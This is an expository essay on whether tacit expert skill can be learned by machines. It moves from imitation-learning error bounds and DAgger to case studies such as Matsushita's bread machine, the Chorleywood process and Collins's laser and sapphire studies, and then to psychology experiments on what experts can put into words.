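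### Copying and being corrected

Imitation learning avoids most of this exploration because the expert's records already contain examples of good actions. Its simplest form is behaviour cloning, in which the program fits a policy to the records without further help. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that small errors can then compound.

Let ε be the probability that the copyist chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert reaches. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and *J*(π) is the expected total cost of following policy π for *T* steps. Ross and Bagnell's bound is

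*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *T*²ε

Suppose a session has 100 pushes and the copyist disagrees with the baker on one push in 1,000. On the baker's dough, the copyist makes an average of *T*ε = 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 slips per session. Each slip can spoil all the remaining pushes, of which there are at most 100. The copyist can therefore do worse than the baker by as much as 100² × 0.001 = 10, the equivalent of getting ten pushes in every hundred completely wrong.

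One slip can do so much damage because it leaves the copyist with dough in a condition the baker never allowed. She eases off when she feels the dough getting too tight, so her records contain plenty of good dough and hardly any torn dough. Suppose the copyist pushes a little too hard on the twelfth push. The readings on the thirteenth resemble nothing in the records, so the fitting did little to determine what the network does next. It may well push badly again, leaving the dough even less like any in the records.

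*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes this happening in two video games. In a kart race on a track floating in space, a program learned to steer from a human player's laps. More laps did not make it fall off less often, because the laps were all similar and did not show how to recover. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The program trained to copy it sometimes ended up right against an obstacle and stayed stuck there.

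Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation):

1. The expert performs the task, and the program fits a policy to the record.
2. The program performs the task with that policy, and the expert supplies the action she would have taken in each state it reaches.
3. The program adds these corrections to the record, fits a new policy to all of it, and goes back to step 2.

In the bakery, the learner would knead while the baker felt its dough and showed what she would do with it. This would take some of her time, but she still wouldn't have to state a rule.

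The bound for a policy trained this way uses a quantity *u*, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. The error rate ε now refers to the states that the learner itself reaches:

*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *uT*ε

If a slip wastes one push, *u* = 1 and the extra loss is at most 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, compared with 10 for plain copying. If it wastes the equivalent of five pushes, the maximum is 0.5. If it ruins the dough for good, *u* can be close to 100, and the bound for learning with correction is then no better than the bound for plain copying.

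The comparison between 10 and 0.1 somewhat overstates the advantage of correction. An error rate of 0.001 is harder to reach on the learner's own dough, which varies more than the master's. The guarantee for DAgger also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*, and it adds a constant that shrinks only with further rounds. In the kart game, though, the program stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds of one lap each.

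Smith's argument that nobody can collect representative data on complex systems applies fairly well to learning by copying alone, since the master's sessions don't represent what the copyist will face. When someone corrects the learner's own attempts, those attempts supply the missing data. Smith could reply that an unfamiliar home differs from every home the learner has practised in. The theorem doesn't cover that case because it assumes practice and performance happen in the same environment.

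### When copying is enough

Foster and colleagues showed that copying does not always suffer from compounding errors. They studied behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is also the usual way to train language models. The network assigns a probability to each possible action, and the penalty is the logarithm of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to what the expert actually did. Suppose that the expert always does the same thing in the same state, that her policy is among the candidates, and that the total score lies between 0 and *R*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the copyist then falls short of the expert by at most

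8*R* log(2|Π|/δ)/*n*

The number of steps, *T*, does not appear in this formula. Suppose there are a million candidate policies, 1,000 recorded sessions and δ = 0.05. If the finished dough gets a single score between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 0.14, whether the kneading takes 100 pushes or 1,000. If each of 100 pushes is instead worth up to one point, *R* = 100 and the bound is 14 points. Under this second scoring rule, the bound grows in proportion to *T*, not *T*².

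The proof counts whole sessions instead of single pushes. A session in which the program always makes the baker's choices goes exactly as the baker's would, so the program can do worse than her only in sessions where it departs from those choices at least once. If the same network handles every push, a longer session also gives more chances to rule out a wrong candidate policy, which offsets the added chances to make a mistake. This advantage disappears if the program learns a separate policy for each push, and the growth with *T*² can return.

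Ross and Bagnell's bound is still correct, because it takes the error rate as given and doesn't specify how many sessions are needed to reach it. But Foster and colleagues also prove that for some sets of candidates, correction can't improve on their result, even when mistakes are easy to repair. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copyist's loss did not grow with the length of the task.

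A human baker would probably break two of the conditions. First, she doesn't push in exactly the same way each time, even on identical dough. The part of the loss that comes from this variation falls only with the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many sessions. Second, her policy may not be among the candidates, as in the missing microphone example. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies this case and treats quadratically compounding errors as the main obstacle to copying from records alone.

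### Continuous movements

The bounds for copying count a step as right only if the learner's action matches the expert's. This makes sense for chess moves or words, but the force and angle of a push can take any value, so no learner will ever match them exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) instead measures how far apart the actions are, and finds that copying can be much worse than the *T*² bound suggests.

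Even in some stable systems, where the effects of a small disturbance die away exponentially fast, any imitator with a smooth, deterministic policy can make much larger errors in use than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. If an error grows by 10% with each step, for example, it is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. A hand that started a hundredth of a millimetre out of place would then be about 14 centimetres out.

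The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own expert. Each expert's policy keeps her own world stable but would destabilise the other. The learner cannot tell from its records which world it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but would not imitate either expert. Any learned policy that imitates well enough on the expert's data destabilises one of the worlds, where small errors then grow into large ones. In a simulation of a difficult case like this, doing nothing eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

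There are several ways around the result. A policy can commit to a short run of actions before observing the state again, which roboticists call action chunking. It can also choose at random among different actions in a way that depends on the state, as diffusion policies do. Both helped in the simulations. Plain copying also works if the expert's demonstrations are spread out enough and her policy brings the system back from disturbances. The baker, for example, might knead some batches that an assistant had deliberately made too tight or too wet, so that the records include how she corrects them.

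Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system itself may be unstable, no method of learning from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case. The learner then has to practise, or the expert has to correct it. Dough that keeps tearing once it has started seems closer to the unstable case, and dough that relaxes after an odd push seems closer to the stable one.

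### Practice and scores

These theorems imply that the obstacle is getting practice and feedback rather than stating the skill. The baker's inability to explain herself is therefore not enough to support the strong limit. Someone defending that limit would have to show, for example, that no sensor can register what she responds to, or that no amount of practice and correction would suffice.

The theorems don't settle how much practice a real craft takes, because nobody knows how many candidate policies it would take to include a master baker's, or the value of *u* for a torn dough. Most of the bounds also describe the worst case, and kneading may be much easier to learn. Robots trained by demonstration and correction are a better source for estimates of the practice needed. Those estimates also matter for forecasts that depend on scarce practice data.

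It is also unclear whether anyone can score the results of a craft. A planner that copies the master needs no scores, but the bounds guarantee only that it will do nearly as well as the master. For a planner that learns by trial, the baker could taste and score each loaf without explaining why, though ten thousand loaves would take her years. Her scores would also have to stay consistent, because the theorems assume a fixed standard. If customers' tastes change, as Collins's account of collective tacit knowledge suggests they will, someone who shares those tastes has to keep scoring.

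## The bread-making machine and other case studies of skill transfer

Sociologists and management researchers have studied several attempts to transfer a real skill from an expert to a machine, or from one laboratory to another. These studies show what happens in practice, which the theorems about learning from examples do not. The best-known case began with a home bread-making machine that made bad bread.

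### Tanaka and the head baker

In 1985, engineers at Matsushita, a Japanese electronics company, were developing the Home Bakery, a household machine that would knead and bake a loaf. Their first prototype did not make tasty bread. Nonaka and von Krogh (2009), in *Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion*, describe the main problem as mechanical, because the machine could not knead enough air and lightness into the dough. A master baker could not tell the engineers what they needed to know.

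Ikuko Tanaka, a member of the development team, then apprenticed herself to the head baker of the Osaka International Hotel. While working beside him, she noticed that he twisted the dough as well as stretching it. She described the movement to her colleagues as a "twisting stretch", and they redesigned the machine to imitate it. After a long period of development, the machine made good bread.

The management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi made the case famous in their book *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995). In their reading, Tanaka acquired the baker's tacit knowledge by working with him, which they call socialization. She then made it explicit by putting it into words, which they call externalization, and her colleagues could build it into a machine. Nonaka had earlier defined explicit knowledge, in *A Dynamic Theory of Organizational Knowledge Creation* (1994), as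 what people can transmit in "formal, systematic language".

If this reading is right, premise 1 of the argument for a limit (that experts have knowledge they cannot state) matters less than it seems to. The baker could not state what he did, but his apprentice could, and a planner needs only one person to state it. The LSE toolkit contains a relevant objection to Polanyi, that people can draw, mime or write about a gesture even if the person making it has never done so.

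### Testing the claim by baking

Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested Nonaka and Takeuchi's reading by making bread with and without a machine and comparing the actions people performed in each case. They classified the actions using a distinction Collins and Martin Kusch had drawn in 1998 between polimorphic actions, which people vary to suit the social situation, and mimeomorphic actions, which people do the same way every time. A machine can reproduce a mimeomorphic action by repeating the movement.

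This distinction takes some care to apply in a bakery. The baker adjusts the force of each push to how the dough gave under the last one. That variation depends on a physical fact, so a mechanical arm with a pressure sensor could in principle make the same adjustments. If she bakes a softer loaf because the hotel's guests are elderly and would dislike a hard crust, the variation depends on what people expect of one another, so her action is polimorphic.

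Collins and Ribeiro concluded that the machine mimics only a few of the baker's mimeomorphic actions and elsewhere substitutes different actions for hers. The rest of its success depends on other people, whom a master baker does not need. At home, for example, somebody has to buy suitable flour and yeast, measure them, follow the manual and notice when a loaf has gone wrong. They call the machine a social prosthesis. Like an artificial limb, it does an adequate job because people adapt to it and make up for what it can't do. In their view, nobody made the baker's tacit knowledge explicit or built it into the machine.

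This conclusion contradicts Nonaka and Takeuchi, but it doesn't support the strong limit either. If a household can get an acceptable loaf without the baker's knowledge, the goal doesn't require that knowledge, and premise 3 is false for that goal. A defender of the limit could reply that the owner supplies what the machine lacks. She does, but her knowledge is that of an ordinary adult with a manual, not a master baker, though it may still be hard for a machine to acquire. A planner that had to bake unattended would also have to do her part of the work.

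### How much did the twist matter?

In *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, Gourlay doubts that the evidence supports either conversion. Nonaka and Takeuchi sometimes describe the problem as the taste of the bread and sometimes as the kneading. Gourlay argues that taste depends on the ingredients, the maturing of the dough and the baking, but not on kneading. If taste was the problem, the engineers probably solved it incidentally through one of their many other changes, then credited the twist. People often misjudge why they succeeded, and Gourlay notes that even scientists do. If kneading was the problem, Tanaka's observation may well have helped, but the published description is too vague to show exactly what the twist was.

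He may be separating taste and kneading too sharply. Kneading develops the gluten, the network of proteins that holds gas in the dough, so it affects how light a loaf is, and people who call bread tasty may partly mean its texture. A more serious problem is the lack of a comparison. To measure what the twist contributed, the engineers would have had to bake with two machines identical except for the twist. They experimented a lot with prototypes, but Gourlay says that Nonaka and Takeuchi did not report what part these experiments played in the machine's development.

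Gourlay gives a simpler explanation, in which Tanaka learned by doing and the engineers then designed a new task. They needed a machine to make bread that customers would find similar to a chef's, and they changed the problem until a machine could handle it. He compares this to flight, which people did not achieve by watching and mimicking birds. He also points out that British bakers in the 1940s commonly used machines to knead large quantities of dough, while much of the rest of the process remained a craft.

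Nonaka and von Krogh defend the idea of conversion by placing tacit and explicit knowledge on a continuum. Bodily skill is at the tacit end, and they agree that nobody can represent it in words, drawings or manuals. They say that Tanaka's apprenticeship extended her own knowledge and that the phrase "twisting stretch" extended the team's, but that the phrase was never supposed to represent what the baker knew. They also accept the Dreyfus brothers' view that software can never fully capture an expert's knowledge. But they maintain that people can draw on such knowledge to produce explicit knowledge, and use that explicit knowledge to automate a process.

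If the phrase does not represent the baker's knowledge, as this defence holds, the case can't show that anyone put that knowledge into words, which is most of what would matter for a planner. Nonaka and von Krogh also cite surveys, but these are indirect evidence. In one, 105 managers in Japanese firms reported how much time they spent on various activities, which researchers had grouped under socialization, externalization and two other processes. Such answers cannot show that anyone wrote down a particular skill. Nonaka had also expected metaphor to be important in externalization, but the survey did not find that it was.

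The phrase may still have been a useful hint. A machine can move dough in many ways, and from those two words the engineers would have known which to try first. They could then have used prototypes to find the speeds and shapes that the phrase left out. On this account, as the weak limit predicts, Matsushita needed an apprenticeship and some rounds of testing because the baker could not explain what he did.

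### Bread by the watt-hour

In 1961, scientists at the British Baking Industries Research Association in Chorleywood found a way to make bread without copying the baker's technique. Dough traditionally develops over many hours of fermentation, but in the Chorleywood process a powerful mixer develops it in about three minutes. The mixer stops when it has put a set amount of energy into each kilogram of dough, about 11 watt-hours for standard British flour (Tucker, 2019, *Chorleywood Bread Process*).

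The arithmetic is simple. If the mixer delivers a power *P* to each kilogram and the flour needs an energy *E*, mixing takes

*t* = *E*/*P*

A Chorleywood mixer that delivers 220 watts per kilogram of dough takes 180 seconds to supply 11 watt-hours (39,600 joules) per kilogram. Stronger flour might need 13 watt-hours per kilogram, which would take the same mixer about 213 seconds. A baker adjusts to a new sack of flour by feel, but the Chorleywood operator can change one number, the energy target. Somebody still has to find the right target for each flour, for example by mixing trial batches.

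*Factors Affecting Mechanical Dough Development* (Kilborn and Tipples, 1972) found that the total work must exceed a minimum that depends on the flour, and that the mixer must turn faster than a minimum speed that depends on both the flour and the mixer. A planner could check both with instruments. These measurements would replace the toy bakery's elasticity number, which had to come from the baker's thumb.

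The recipe also changes, because the process needs vitamin C, which acts on the gluten with the help of oxygen from the air, and a small amount of hard fat or emulsifier. Nearly all large bakeries also apply a partial vacuum late in mixing, which produces many small, thin-walled bubbles that make the bread softer.

Other methods also substitute for the baker's hands. Kilborn and Tipples (1974), in *Implications of the Mechanical Development of Bread Dough*, premixed the ingredients slowly, then passed the dough twice through pairs of rollers, folded it in two and repeated this until the dough was fully developed, after about 15 folds. Frazier describes further mechanical processes from Australia, Britain and North America, as well as additives that reduce the mixing energy the dough needs.

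People disagree about the quality of Chorleywood bread. Tucker lists as advantages a finer, whiter crumb, a more consistent shape, longer-lasting softness and a lower price. He works for Campden BRI, the successor to the association that invented the process. The Real Bread Campaign, which opposes such methods, argues that dough made this way develops less depth of flavour and aroma than dough left to ferment naturally. Both have an interest, and neither claim comes from a blind tasting. Buyers, at least, accepted the bread. An undated article in Tes, a British magazine for teachers, complains about the taste but says Chorleywood bread made up around 80% of the bread eaten in Britain by 1972.

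Chorleywood is strong evidence against premise 3 for cheap, soft, uniform loaves, because one working substitute proves that the baker's touch was not required. It does not prove this for every loaf. Tucker reports that some French bakers use the process to make stick loaves, but not the classic baguette. Even if the campaign is right that the process loses flavour, that would not support a limit based on tacit knowledge. The campaign blames the missing hours of fermentation, and a machine can leave dough to stand for as long as a person can.

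Factory bread-making still requires expertise. Cauvain (2012), in *Wheat Proteins*, recounts that when the inventors used the flour British bakeries used at the time, their loaves were too big for the bread bags. They solved this with a traditional baker's method, lowering the protein content by about one percentage point. Cauvain adds that no universal flour test can predict bread quality, partly because bakeries use so many different processes, so people still have to bake with a flour to find out how it behaves. Much of the skill has moved from handling each batch of dough to setting up the process, and people can put at least part of that skill into words.

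### A laser built from a circuit diagram

The bakers at Chorleywood could change the process because customers cared only about the loaf. A scientist who wants to repeat someone else's experiment has less freedom to change the procedure, so laboratories are a good place to see how much of a skill written instructions can convey.

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure (TEA) laser. In the late 1960s, many groups were trying to get more power from gas lasers by raising the gas pressure. At high pressure, an electrical discharge tends to collapse into an arc instead of exciting the gas evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this problem by using pulses too short for an arc to form and sending them across the laser beam's path, which kept the voltage manageable. It had a working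 laser early in 1968 but did not announce it until 1970.

The equipment for the laser cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Collins interviewed members of every laboratory he studied. He chose this laser partly because visible differences between the devices helped him trace what the builders had learned from one another. It was also easy to tell whether someone had acquired the skill, because the laser either worked or did not.

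Written sources alone were never enough. Nobody succeeded with information from a middleman either, according to a passage from Collins's 1985 book *Changing Order* quoted on a web page titled *Collins*.

In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gave an example of what the written sources left out. A scientist building the laser from only a circuit diagram would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead to the top electrode would then be too long, and the laser would not work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

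The physics explains why a few extra centimetres matter. A wire has inductance, which slows any change in the current through it. When a capacitor of capacitance *C* discharges through an inductance *L*, and resistance is small, the current takes a time of

*t* = (π/2)√(*LC*)

to reach its peak. The inductance of a lead grows roughly in proportion to its length. If the lead accounts for most of the inductance, making it four times as long doubles this time. The laser depended on very short pulses, so a slow one could defeat the design. A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect, but not how far apart to put them.

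In 1974, Collins made the stronger claim that all knowledge consists partly of tacit rules "which may be impossible to formulate in principle". His example was the letter *x* in algebra. It means the same in chalk as in print, it can stand for anything, and it sometimes has to stand for the same thing twice. Collins argued that a full list of such rules would come to resemble a list of every use anyone has made of *x*, and would be no guide to the next one.

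The capacitor example does not support this thesis. "Keep the lead to the top electrode short" is a one-line instruction that somebody could have published. The study shows that the accounts available to these laboratories were not enough, but it can't rule out that a better account would have been, because nobody gave the builders one written by someone who had seen where newcomers went wrong. Such a manual might have been long, and its author might still have missed something, but only a trial could settle whether it was enough. Pinch (2013) also questions the conclusions Collins draws from some of his examples.

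### The sapphire measurements

Collins's later study included a failure that lasted much longer. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire had an extremely high quality factor, or *Q*, a measure of how slowly a vibrating object stops ringing. Physicists wanted high-*Q* mirrors for the next generation of gravitational-wave detectors. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that the Moscow group had measured values up to 4 × 10⁸ at room temperature. Until the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow had got above about 5 × 10⁷.

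If *f* is the frequency of the vibration and τ is the time it takes to fall to about 37% of its original size, then

*Q* = π*f*τ

The crystals rang at about 40,000 vibrations per second. At that frequency, the best Moscow value corresponds to a τ of about 53 minutes, and the best Western value to less than seven. (Collins gives ringing times of up to tens of years, but this does not fit his own report that about 20 minutes is enough for a good measurement.)

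To take the measurement, a scientist hangs the crystal in a loop of thread or wire inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing, and uses a laser to watch the vibration die away. Some energy always leaks into the thread, so the measured *Q* combines the losses in the crystal with the losses in the suspension:

1/*Q*(measured) = 1/*Q*(crystal) + 1/*Q*(suspension)

If a Western laboratory measured a *Q* of 5 × 10⁷ in a crystal whose true *Q* was 4 × 10⁸, the suspension would have been dissipating seven times as much energy as the crystal. The Moscow group's skill lay largely in avoiding such losses, for example by hanging the crystal from a Chinese silk thread lubricated with pig grease.

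In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a member of the Moscow group, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high *Q*. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group worked on it for three weeks with 20 different suspensions, but their best result was 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him about it, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had told them. He returned with another piece in 1999, and after spending 90 hours in the laboratory in a week, the group measured a *Q* of more than 10⁸.

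The leader of the Glasgow group told Collins that he and Checkhov hardly needed to talk. Checkhov would look at what they were doing and change something slightly, and the results would improve. If he said a change would make things worse, it did. This resembles the training method in which an expert corrects the learner's own attempts, and it worked after about three weeks of contact over a year. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford on an American-grown crystal, with no Russian present. This makes it unlikely that the Moscow results depended on special Russian crystals, as some had suspected.

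The 20-year delay is a poor measure of how hard the skill was to pass on, because Collins attributes only part of it to tacit knowledge. The Cold War had kept the groups apart, and some Western physicists did not trust the Russian results. Trust affected how long they kept trying, since physicists who doubt a result have less reason to keep looking for their own mistakes. The Glasgow group came to trust the Russian measurements after a few days in Moscow, before seeing a high value, and continued through months of failure. *A little knowledge* (2014), a Nature editorial that discusses the dispute, calls the significance of expertise passed on by direct contact "moot".

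Collins defines tacit knowledge in this study as what people can pass on by personal contact but "cannot, or have not" written down in formulas, diagrams or instructions. This definition covers cases that fit the strong limit as well as many that fit only the weak one. He lists five kinds of knowledge that a visit can transfer:

- Experts may keep tricks to themselves, or a journal may have no room for them (concealed knowledge).
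- The expert and the learner may pay attention to different variables, so that neither raises the one that matters (mismatched salience).
- Some things are easier to point at or feel than to describe (ostensive knowledge).
- An expert may do something important without realising that it matters (unrecognised knowledge).
- People do some things, such as forming acceptable sentences in their own language, without knowing how (uncognised or uncognisable knowledge).

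Only the last of these could support a strong limit, and even there Collins leaves open whether science will eventually explain such abilities. He writes that this kind of knowledge plays no major part in the sapphire case. The capacitor lead seems to be an example of mismatched salience. Tanaka's twist seems to be unrecognised knowledge, since the baker apparently did not know it was worth mentioning. Collins suggests that adding a little information to experimental reports could help others repeat the work. He also writes that esoteric procedures become routine when scientists learn to explain what they had been doing without noticing, or when somebody packages the experiment in equipment that a newcomer can simply switch on. In 2001, he thought the sapphire measurement was heading toward such equipment.

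## Experiments on what human experts can put into words

A case study like Tanaka's can rarely show whether an expert could not describe what he did or just never thought to mention it. An experimenter can measure how well people do a task, ask them what they know about it, and see whether their performance and their answers change together. Such experiments test premise 1 of the argument for a limit, that experts have knowledge they cannot state.

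### Learning without remembering

H.M. had severe epilepsy, and surgeons treated it by removing part of the temporal lobe on each side of his brain. Afterward he forgot events soon after they happened. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (Stanley and Krakauer, 2013) describes how the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his arm only in a mirror. This is awkward because the mirror reverses some directions, so a movement that feels right sends the pencil the wrong way. H.M. improved over three days, but each day he did not remember having done the task before, and it did not even feel familiar.

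Many neuroscientists concluded that being skilled at something does not require knowing facts about it. Stanley and Krakauer object that H.M. was given spoken instructions every time and used them, even though he later forgot doing so. They also cite a 2010 study in which Roy and Park gave amnesic patients unfamiliar tools that nobody could figure out how to use without being told. The patients' movements improved from day to day, but only because someone explained the tools again each day. A person who needs that explanation every time would hardly count as skilled with the tool.

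Stanley and Krakauer therefore split a motor skill into two parts. Knowledge of facts selects the right action, and practice makes the action smoother and less variable. They call the second part motor acuity and compare it to getting better at seeing which way a line tilts. Part of their evidence for the first is that skilled people can make mistakes on purpose. Ryle's example was a clown who trips just as clumsy people do, but deliberately and when the children are looking. If experts simply saw what to do, as Dreyfus claimed, then on Stanley and Krakauer's account an expert tennis player would be like H.M. at mirror drawing, with motor acuity but without the knowledge that selects the right action.

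Toner (2014), in *Knowledge of facts mediate “continuous improvement” in elite sport*, supports this view, agreeing that elite athletes rely on knowledge of facts to keep improving. Van Dijk and Bongers (2013), in *Knowledge and skill*, reply that Stanley and Krakauer come close to contradicting themselves, because they argue that skill depends on knowledge while treating the two as separate kinds of thing. The split may also be less clean than Stanley and Krakauer suggest. *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* tests whether people can learn where to aim without intending to. The experimenters shifted a cursor by half a degree more on each trial, which made a deliberate aiming strategy hard to use. They also delayed the feedback by 1.5 seconds, because a delay almost abolishes the other unconscious process, which recalibrates the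 movement itself. If people still learn where to aim without intending to, knowledge of facts is not the only thing that selects actions.

Even if Stanley and Krakauer are right, experts might still be unable to tell a planner what they know. Stanley and Krakauer say that someone can know a fact without being able to put it into words. One of their examples is a punch-drunk boxer who is good at fighting left-handers but can explain how only by swinging his fists and saying "this is how you fight a southpaw". The sentence is useless to anyone who cannot see the swing. A planner could learn from a film of it, but that would be imitation learning.

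H.M.'s case is weak evidence for premise 1 for a simpler reason. He had lost his memory of the practice sessions, which is different from being unable to describe a skill. He was also a single patient. Still, his improvement shows that practice can refine a movement without memories of earlier attempts.

### The sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, looked for a similar separation in three experiments on people controlling computer simulations. The best known of these simulations is a sugar factory. In its standard version, the player sets the size of the workforce each round and tries to hold output at a target. The computer calculates the output from a rule that the player does not see:

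*P*ₜ = 2*W*ₜ − *P*ₜ₋₁ + *r*

Here *P* is the output in thousands of tons, *W* is the workforce in hundreds, and *r* is a random number that can be −1, 0 or 1. Both *P* and *W* stay between 1 and 12. Suppose the last output was 6 and the player hires 800 workers. Ignoring *r*, the factory produces 2 × 8 − 6 = 10. If the player keeps 800 workers, the factory produces 16 − 10 = 6 in the next round, then 10 again. The rule is hard to guess because the same decision gives a different result from one round to the next.

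Practice made people better at controlling the system but no better at answering written questions about it. Spoken instruction improved their answers but not their control. It seems that people could not put into words what they had learned through practice, or apply what they had been told.

But Berry and Broadbent also found that people controlled the system better if they received the instruction and then had to talk while they worked. Talking without the instruction made no difference. So the instruction must have contained something useful that people did not apply until they had to keep putting it into words.

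In 1994, the psychologists David Shanks and Mark St John objected that the tests in such experiments can miss knowledge that people have, either because a test covers something other than what guides their actions or because it is less sensitive than the performance it is compared with. The sugar factory has 144 combinations of workforce and previous output (12 × 12), and a good player who keeps both between 8 and 10 meets only nine of them. If the questions range over the whole system, most concern situations she has never seen, so she could do badly on the questionnaire even if she knows exactly what she is doing near the target.

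The skill could be stated regardless of what the players knew, because a programmer had written the rule. To reach an output of 9, a player needs a workforce of (9 + *P*ₜ₋₁)/2, rounded to a whole number. A planner that had this formula would need no practice. The experiments are therefore evidence about what people learn to say from practice, not about what someone else could work out and tell a machine.

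### A strategy that stopped working

Sometimes people successfully follow an exact description of a task and then get worse at it. In Mazzoni and Krakauer's *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation* (2006), 18 people turned their wrists to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets spaced 45° apart on a circle. The computer then rotated the cursor's path 45° counterclockwise. After one group had made two large errors, the experimenters told them exactly what had happened and that they could correct for it by aiming at the next target clockwise.

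Let *s* be the angle by which a person deliberately aims clockwise of the target, and *a* any further clockwise turn that she adds without noticing. The cursor then misses the target by

*e* = *s* + *a* − 45°

At first *a* is zero, so aiming 45° to the side should give no error, and errors did fall almost to zero at once. But as the trials went on, the cursor drifted toward the neighbouring target. If a person's wrist had picked up an extra 10°, for example, she would miss by 10° while following the instructions perfectly.

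The drift was unconscious learning. When Mazzoni and Krakauer told the group to drop the strategy and aim straight at the target, the average error was 19°, well below the 45° expected from people who had not adapted. Over the first 24 movements, the group had adapted about as fast as a second group that had no strategy. In a further check without the rotation, people aimed at the neighbouring target and, when asked to stop, did so within one movement, so the lasting errors did not come from a habit of aiming to the side.

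Mazzoni and Krakauer explain the drift with a forward model, a part of the motor system that predicts where a movement will take the cursor. It is the nervous system's counterpart of a planner's world model. When someone aims at the neighbouring target, the forward model predicts that the cursor will go there. The cursor goes to the correct target instead, and the motor system adjusts to reduce the difference between prediction and result, even though the person wanted that result.

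Shanks and St John's objection is weaker here. Mazzoni and Krakauer point out that participants would not have been surprised by their growing errors if they had knowingly been correcting their movements toward the neighbouring target. In interviews afterward, all of them said they had been frustrated at getting worse, and none knew what they had been learning to do with their wrists.

Later experiments suggest that "overrides" in the title is too strong. *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, a study of 30 people, also reports that unconscious learning can defeat a strategy under some conditions, but it found that people can regain accuracy if they adjust the strategy. *Understanding implicit and explicit sensorimotor learning through neural dynamics* reports an experiment by Benson and colleagues in which using a strategy reduced unconscious learning. In *Implicit Visuomotor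 Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, Wilterson and Taylor (2021) trained people for five days in a row to see whether unconscious learning would eventually take over from deliberate aiming, but unconscious learning levelled off even with the longer training.

The conflict comes from how people are built. The full correction for the rotated cursor is one number, 45°, and a machine given that number could subtract it from every movement without drifting. This fits Collins's view that the difficulty of somatic tacit knowledge lies more in the human body than in the task.

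### What surgeons leave out

Surgery is more complex than laboratory tasks, and surgeons have a practical interest in how much an expert can tell a student. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, point out that surgical training relies on experts to describe procedures fully and accurately, but research in several fields suggests that they often leave out critical judgements and decisions. Yates, Feldon and Clark, in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, estimate that experts omit about 70% of the decisions in a complex task. The usual explanation is that years of practice make the decisions automatic, so experts no longer notice making them.

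Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods for recovering what experts leave out. The interviewer breaks the task into small steps and asks about each one. A baker might be asked how she knows when to stop kneading, what she would do if the dough were still sticky, and what would make her throw the batch away. *Trauma simulation training* reports a trial of a tool for teaching surgeons to repair a broken thigh bone with a metal rod. Experienced surgeons decided the tool's content through the Delphi process, in which experts give their answers separately, see a summary of what the others said, and revise.

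*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes a way to measure the omissions. The researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure that opens the airway through the front of the neck, and transcribed what the experts said. They then interviewed the same experts using cognitive task analysis. Comparing the interviews with the transcripts gives the share of steps that each expert left out while teaching.

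If the complete list has *N* decisions and an expert mentions *k* of them, the share she omits is 1 − *k*/*N*. With 50 decisions on the list and 15 mentioned, it is 70%. But the list comes from what experts say in interviews, so every omission the researchers count is something an expert could state when asked. Decisions that no interview brings out are missing from both *k* and *N*. If there were another 50 of those, the expert would have omitted 85 out of 100, but the study's figure would still be 70%.

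A figure obtained this way measures relational tacit knowledge, the kind that people happen not to have said. It cannot support the strong limit, although people could easily mistake it for the share of expertise that is impossible to put into words. An engineer who only asked a surgeon to describe an operation might still build a planner that lacked most of the surgeon's decisions.

It is less certain how much the interviews recover. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* reports that surgical experts described an average of 22% more steps when prompted through cognitive task analysis. An expert who leaves out 70% of decisions, mentioning only 30 out of 100, would have to mention 233% more to cover them all. The 22% counts steps and the 70% counts decisions, which may explain some of the gap. A step can be an action, such as making an incision, which an expert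 may be less likely to forget than the reason for making it there. Prompting may also recover only part of what is missing.

A better test is whether students learn more from the recovered material. In 2013, Tofel-Grehl and Feldon combined studies of training designed with cognitive task analysis. They found an average effect of *g* = 0.871, which *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* also reports. Hedges's *g* is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary), with a small correction for small samples. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, this effect would be a difference of almost nine points. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average student trained this way would score higher than about 81% of the comparison group.

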